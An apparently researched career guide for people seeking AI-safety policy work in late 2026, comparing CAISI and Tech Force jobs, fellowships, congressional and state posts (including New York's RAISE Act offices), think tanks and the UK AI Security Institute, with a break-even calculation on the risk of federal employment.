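CAISI's last widely advertised research post paid $120,579 to $195,200, in Washington or San Francisco. Applications were open from December 4 to 29, 2025, and applicants had to be US citizens, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The top of that salary range was also the cap on most federal salaries that year. FAS estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often receive about twice the cap, and senior researchers five times or more.

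CAISI has few openings now. On September 30, 2026, NIST listed all six CAISI teams as "not hiring at this time," less than a year after its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page had invited software engineers, biologists and cyber experts to get in touch. One partial exception is Applied Systems, which takes part in a research associateship run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. The 2025 page also offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, and applicants could ask whether those are still open.

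When hiring restarts, a doctorate alone may not be enough. Under the technical staff notice, applicants cannot use education to qualify and need a year of specialized experience at a fairly senior level. Unpaid work counts, so a recent PhD should present research as experience. The résumé cannot exceed two pages.

The U.S. Tech Force is the largest alternative, with salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 according to MeriTalk. Its target of 1,000 hires is ambitious by past standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that a Biden-era drive to recruit AI talent hired around 250 people in a year. Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Salvador and colleagues.

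Passing Tech Force's selection process does not guarantee a job. OPM screens applicants and puts the successful ones on shared lists, and agencies then decide whom to hire and pay. OPM wanted the first cohort at work by the end of March 2026 (Fortune, 2025), but it sent agencies the first two lists, for software and data engineers, only that month (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026). In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies on June 2 that 1,829 qualified technology candidates from Tech Force and other programs were still available. Applicants should keep their current job until an agency makes a firm offer, and ask whether the team does any safety work.

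Fellowships are smaller but more focused on AI. The Horizon Fellowship trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and places them in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. In a job notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service says it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was adding 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments. More than 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, according to the program's description in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). That figure is Horizon's own and does not show how many alumni joined federal agencies.

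TechCongress places technologists in Congress. Of the 130 fellows it has placed, 30 became full-time congressional staff and five more were about to, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The two rates are not comparable, because TechCongress's count leaves out fellows who found policy work elsewhere.

Politico reported in 2023 that much of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics objected to a funder with links to leading AI companies supporting staff in the offices that write AI policy, and thought it would steer attention away from present harms and toward speculative dangers. Some colleagues will probably know about this, so fellows may need to explain who pays them.

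### A break-even example

A calculation can show how much better a federal job has to be to justify its risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a job outside government produces 1 unit of social impact a year and the federal job produces v. Over two years, the outside job produces 2 units.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the federal job ends after six months, followed by six months of searching and one year in the outside job. That path is worth 0.5v + 1. If the federal job lasts, it is worth 2v. The expected total is 0.7 × 2v + 0.3 × (0.5v + 1), or 1.55v + 0.3. Setting this equal to 2 gives a v of about 1.10, so the federal job has to be about 10% more valuable per year than the outside one to break even.

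The same calculation can account for CAISI's unpublished findings. If there is a 50% chance that not publishing them halves the value of the federal work, the work's expected value falls by a quarter and the break-even point rises to about 1.46.

| Assumptions | 30% chance of losing the job | 60% chance of losing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month search | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| Twelve-month search | 1.19 | 1.55 |
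| Six-month search, 50% chance that secrecy halves the value | 1.46 | 1.70 |

If finding another job would take six months, doubling the risk of dismissal matters less than the chance that nobody can use the findings. So an applicant who can get only one clear answer from a CAISI manager should probably ask who reads the work. An applicant who cares only about reaching officials can leave out the secrecy penalty.

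The length of the job search is the weakest assumption, because there seem to be no good figures on how long dismissed federal staff took to find new work. The table therefore also includes a search of a full year. A guaranteed job to return to would remove the problem, because with no search the break-even point is exactly 1, however likely the dismissal. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with the home institution. A researcher who arranges this, with a written right to return, takes much less risk than one who resigns.

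The calculation leaves out the stress of not knowing whether the job will last, and it leaves out income, which could be the largest cost for an engineer leaving an AI company. It also assumes the outside job is perfectly secure. Finally, it omits career capital, which could strengthen the case for either job. Two years of testing frontier models might lead to better jobs later, but someone dismissed after six months with no published work would gain much less.

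## Congress, state government, think tanks and the UK institute compared

At the end of 2026, Congress probably has the most openings of the four main alternatives to an executive branch job, because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and need staff for their new majorities. State jobs are less competitive, but some exist to enforce laws that Congress could override. Many think tanks hire non-citizens, and their staff often move into government when an allied party takes power. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a much larger budget than CAISI, its US counterpart, and still publishes test results, but it has closed at least one recent policy post to Americans.

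| | Who can apply | Pay | Job security | What the work can change | Way back to federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Mainly US citizens; some posts take green card holders | Low at entry | Tied to elections | Laws, budgets, oversight of agencies | Strong, but with a party label |
| State government | Depends on the state and post | Varies by state | Weakest in legislatures | Binding rules for AI companies, unless Congress overrides them | Useful skills, fewer Washington contacts |
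| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Many take non-citizens | About $70,000 to $220,000 in mid-2025 | Some fixed terms | Only what officials can be persuaded to do | Strong when an allied party wins |
| UK AISI | Some posts take only UK nationals | £44,195 to £48,620 for a 2025 policy post | 24 months for that post | UK policy and public knowledge of AI risks | Uncertain |

### Congress

The 2025 hiring freeze did not apply to Congress because the president does not control its hiring. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Positions with Members and Committees*, the House is made up of several hundred separate employers with about 10,000 staff in total. Applicants have to contact offices one at a time or submit a résumé to a shared bank. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Employment Resources* links to the main résumé banks, some of which the parties run.

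Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the midterms (Associated Press, *Congress returns to a changed Washington after GOP's election wipeout*, KSL), which started a large round of hiring. By the end of November, lawmakers and experts on Congress were urging former federal employees to apply for thousands of staff jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Former federal employees urged to apply for thousands of congressional staff jobs*). They think people who have worked in agencies can improve oversight and help federal programs run better. Someone who left a federal AI post in 2025 can therefore present that experience as an advantage.

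Much of the early demand is for lawyers. *Now hiring* (Macagnone 2026) describes Democrats staffing major committees to investigate the Trump administration. The number they can hire depends on committee budgets, which the House had not settled by mid-November. In 2025, the House spent $12.9 million on its Oversight committee and $13.1 million on Judiciary.

Some of this oversight will concern AI. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive about whether the company's chips had reached China through a customer. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings once Democrats take control in January.

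Republicans lose the committee chairs and control over which bills come up, and some of their committee staff will presumably lose their jobs. Democrats who join now face the same risk after the 2028 election.

Competition for these jobs can be fierce. A former Harris staffer told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, about applying for 70 jobs after being laid off, 25 of them on Capitol Hill, and being rejected even after writing tests and several rounds of interviews. This is only one person's experience, but even thousands of vacancies may not be enough for so many former campaign and agency staff.

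Staff rise much faster in Congress than in agencies. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and most posts require few formal credentials. But staff often work more than 60 hours a week while Congress is in session, and a junior aide may cover so many subjects that they have little time for AI.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours expects staff to have more impact in Senate offices than House offices, on committees than in members' personal offices, and with the majority than the minority. An effective House member can still achieve more than some senators. Because committee jobs are harder to get, people often join the personal staff of a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee, according to 80,000 Hours' 2026 review. The House Science Committee would suit someone who had hoped to work at CAISI,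 because it oversees NIST.

Entry-level pay is poor, though senior staff earn more reasonable salaries. Fresh Gov Jobs' *Green & Gold Congressional Aide* (2026) lists $56,000 to $68,000 for a two-year House fellowship for veterans and military families, but the site warned that the repeated advertisement might not be for a live vacancy.

The main attraction of working in Congress is the chance to write laws, which a president cannot revoke alone. By December 2026, members had introduced three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

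Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but think its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

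Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most proposals have to be attached to something Congress must approve anyway, such as the annual defense bill. President Trump could also veto any that pass. But if one of these bills became law, the new regulator would need staff, and people who had helped define its powers would be strong candidates.

Congressional experience also helps people get federal jobs in general. According to 80,000 Hours, three years on the Hill often count for more in Washington than three at a think tank. But Hill work also associates staff with a party, so a Democratic aide has little chance of a political appointment before 2029, although career posts remain formally open to them.

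### State government

CAISI's agreements with AI companies are voluntary, but California and New York have laws that bind some of the same companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for mitigating catastrophic risks and to report major safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services. It also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

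New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Violations carry civil penalties.

Two New York offices will carry out the RAISE Act. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will register developers and oversee incident reports. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that DIGIT is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general's office will lead enforcement through a unit called ASSET, which it announced on November 17, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee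 AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Both offices are at an early stage. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, as deputy director. It will presumably need more people to handle the reports that start arriving in January. ASSET's first head came from elsewhere in the attorney general's office. The unit is also meant to supply technical expertise for investigations, so it may hire engineers as well as lawyers. Both offices are worth contacting now, before they have settled their teams.

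In California, Newsom told officials in September 2026 to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models. That could create jobs in state agencies and at the auditors. Around mid-2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed an AI policy fellow position at the California Department of Technology that could be done remotely from within the state.

80,000 Hours lists California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the five most promising states for AI policy. It recommends working in their legislatures, governors' offices and the agencies that implement AI policy. Illinois is not on the list but is now worth considering. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

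A state job with "AI" in the title may have little to do with catastrophic risk. For example, GovTech's *Maryland's New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026) reports that the state's senior adviser for responsible AI works on using AI in public services and economic development. In a November survey cited by StateScoop, an association of state chief information officers found that at least 46 states had someone directing their AI initiatives. However, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

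Because staffs are small, one capable recruit can also have unusual influence. State jobs are generally less competitive than federal ones and give people more responsibility early on. The skills people learn in them transfer well to Washington, though their contacts may be less useful there.

Job security depends on the type of post. Some legislative jobs last only for a session, and others disappear when a member retires or loses a seat. The Texas legislature does most of its work in five months every two years, while those in California and New York meet year-round and employ permanent staff.

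### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal preemption is the main risk to state AI work. When Congress passes a law within its constitutional powers, it can override conflicting state laws or bar states from regulating a subject at all.

Congress came close to limiting state AI regulation in 2025. In May, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. Senators then proposed a narrower version that tied about $500 million in broadband funding to states agreeing not to pass new AI regulations. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

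Trump tried another approach in December 2025, with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also attached conditions to some federal funding and called for a national framework to replace state rules. StateScoop describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, but New York is preparing to enforce one anyway. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The task force could still persuade a court to block a particular law, and the loss of federal money could discourage a state from passing one.

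Congress has become less likely to preempt strong state laws. In June 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, none of the three main frontier AI bills, including Trahan's own, would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

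Even so, Trahan's part in the June draft shows that some Democrats will consider preemption as part of a deal. StateScoop reports that the draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. Such a bill could add federal testing jobs but reduce the number of state enforcement jobs.

The risk from a federal override is greatest for people whose whole job is enforcing a state's frontier AI law. A legislative aide can move to another subject. ASSET's staff will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, some of which might survive a federal law aimed only at frontier models. Applicants should ask, before accepting a state post, what the team would do if Congress overrode its main statute.

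### Think tanks and advocacy groups

Think tanks research policy and try to get officials to use their ideas. Advocacy groups do similar work but spend more time lobbying. Many think tanks have a tax status that strictly limits lobbying, so someone who wants to push for a particular bill may be happier at an advocacy group.

Neither can make policy directly. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, said that if people judge think tanks by whether governments adopt their policies, "most would probably fail most of the time." But the occasional success can be large, especially when the official or aide who needs an answer already trusts the researcher.

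Pay can compete with the government's. In mid-2025 Peter Wildeford, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), published a list of jobs he recommended. Wildeford, in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, gave these salaries:

| Employer | Post | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Researcher or senior researcher | $81,000 to $220,000 |
| IAPS | Programs associate | $70,000 to $110,000 |
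| Encode, an advocacy group | Policy analyst or director | $110,000 or more |
| Secure AI Project, which works on state bills | Operations head or chief of staff | $115,000 to $160,000 or more |

The top of the IAPS pay range for researchers was higher than the most CAISI offered in its 2025 research notice. IAPS, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) all accepted non-Americans, although CNAS expected them to move to Washington.

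Wildeford listed only fellowships as routes into US agencies. The Horizon Fellowship paid $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, which is more than many entry-level congressional jobs pay. A Princeton program offered $130,000 to $180,000 for a year in a federal or state agency but required at least seven years' experience and an advanced degree.

All the jobs on that list have closed, so it is now useful mainly as a guide to pay. More recently, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, offered a three-month fellowship in Washington, open to both undergraduates and experienced professionals. It runs from January to April 2027 and pays $21,000 plus travel support. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed the deadline as July 12, 2026, so anyone looking in December would have to wait for the next round.

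Former officials are likely to be strong competitors for think tank jobs. Jenny Mattingley of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, who has been trying to help newly unemployed federal workers, told NOTUS that many had spent their careers in public service and still felt drawn to that kind of work. A recent graduate without agency experience may do better applying for research assistant posts or fellowships than competing with former officials for senior research jobs.

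Think tanks are a good place to work between government jobs, for people who do get in. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into an appointment. CNAS offered three-year terms in 2025. A similar term starting in early 2027 would still be running when the next president takes office in January 2029.

RAND suits someone who wants to keep working with agencies in the meantime, because it does contract research for the government and some of its staff can see classified work. People often move back and forth between contractors like RAND and the government.

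### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched its institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and accepts applications on a rolling basis, according to its *Careers* page. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI.

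UK AISI and CAISI had similar name changes, but conditions at the two institutes differ. UK AISI has about $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press comparison carried by ABC News. It also publishes evaluations of leading models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, while CAISI has stopped publishing such evaluations. An evaluator in London can therefore study leading American models and have published work to show a later employer.

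The UK institute's pay may disappoint people coming from American think tanks or AI companies. Wildeford's list included a policy analyst post at £44,195 to £48,620, or roughly $60,000 to $65,000 at the time, plus a pension contribution of nearly 29%. The contract lasted 24 months and required the analyst to spend 40% to 60% of their time in the London office. Technical posts may pay differently, so this range isn't directly comparable with CAISI's salaries for engineers.

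Only UK nationals could apply for that policy post. An American with dual British citizenship would have qualified, but one with only a work visa would not. Technical jobs may not all have the same rule, so American applicants should check the nationality requirement in each advertisement before applying, and ask separately about visas and security vetting.

The institute's director advises ministers and represents Britain in international work on AI safety, according to an advertisement for the post on Jobsgopublic, a public-sector jobs site. The director must also secure the cooperation of leading AI developers. This cooperation matters because the most prominent companies are American, and Britain has less legal power over them than the US government does.

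It is unclear how well a job at the UK institute leads back to US federal work. Experience testing frontier models would be relevant to CAISI, but many federal posts require a security clearance, and 80,000 Hours warns that some foreign ties can make one harder to get. Working for a close ally may cause little trouble, but someone who plans to return should get advice on this before accepting.
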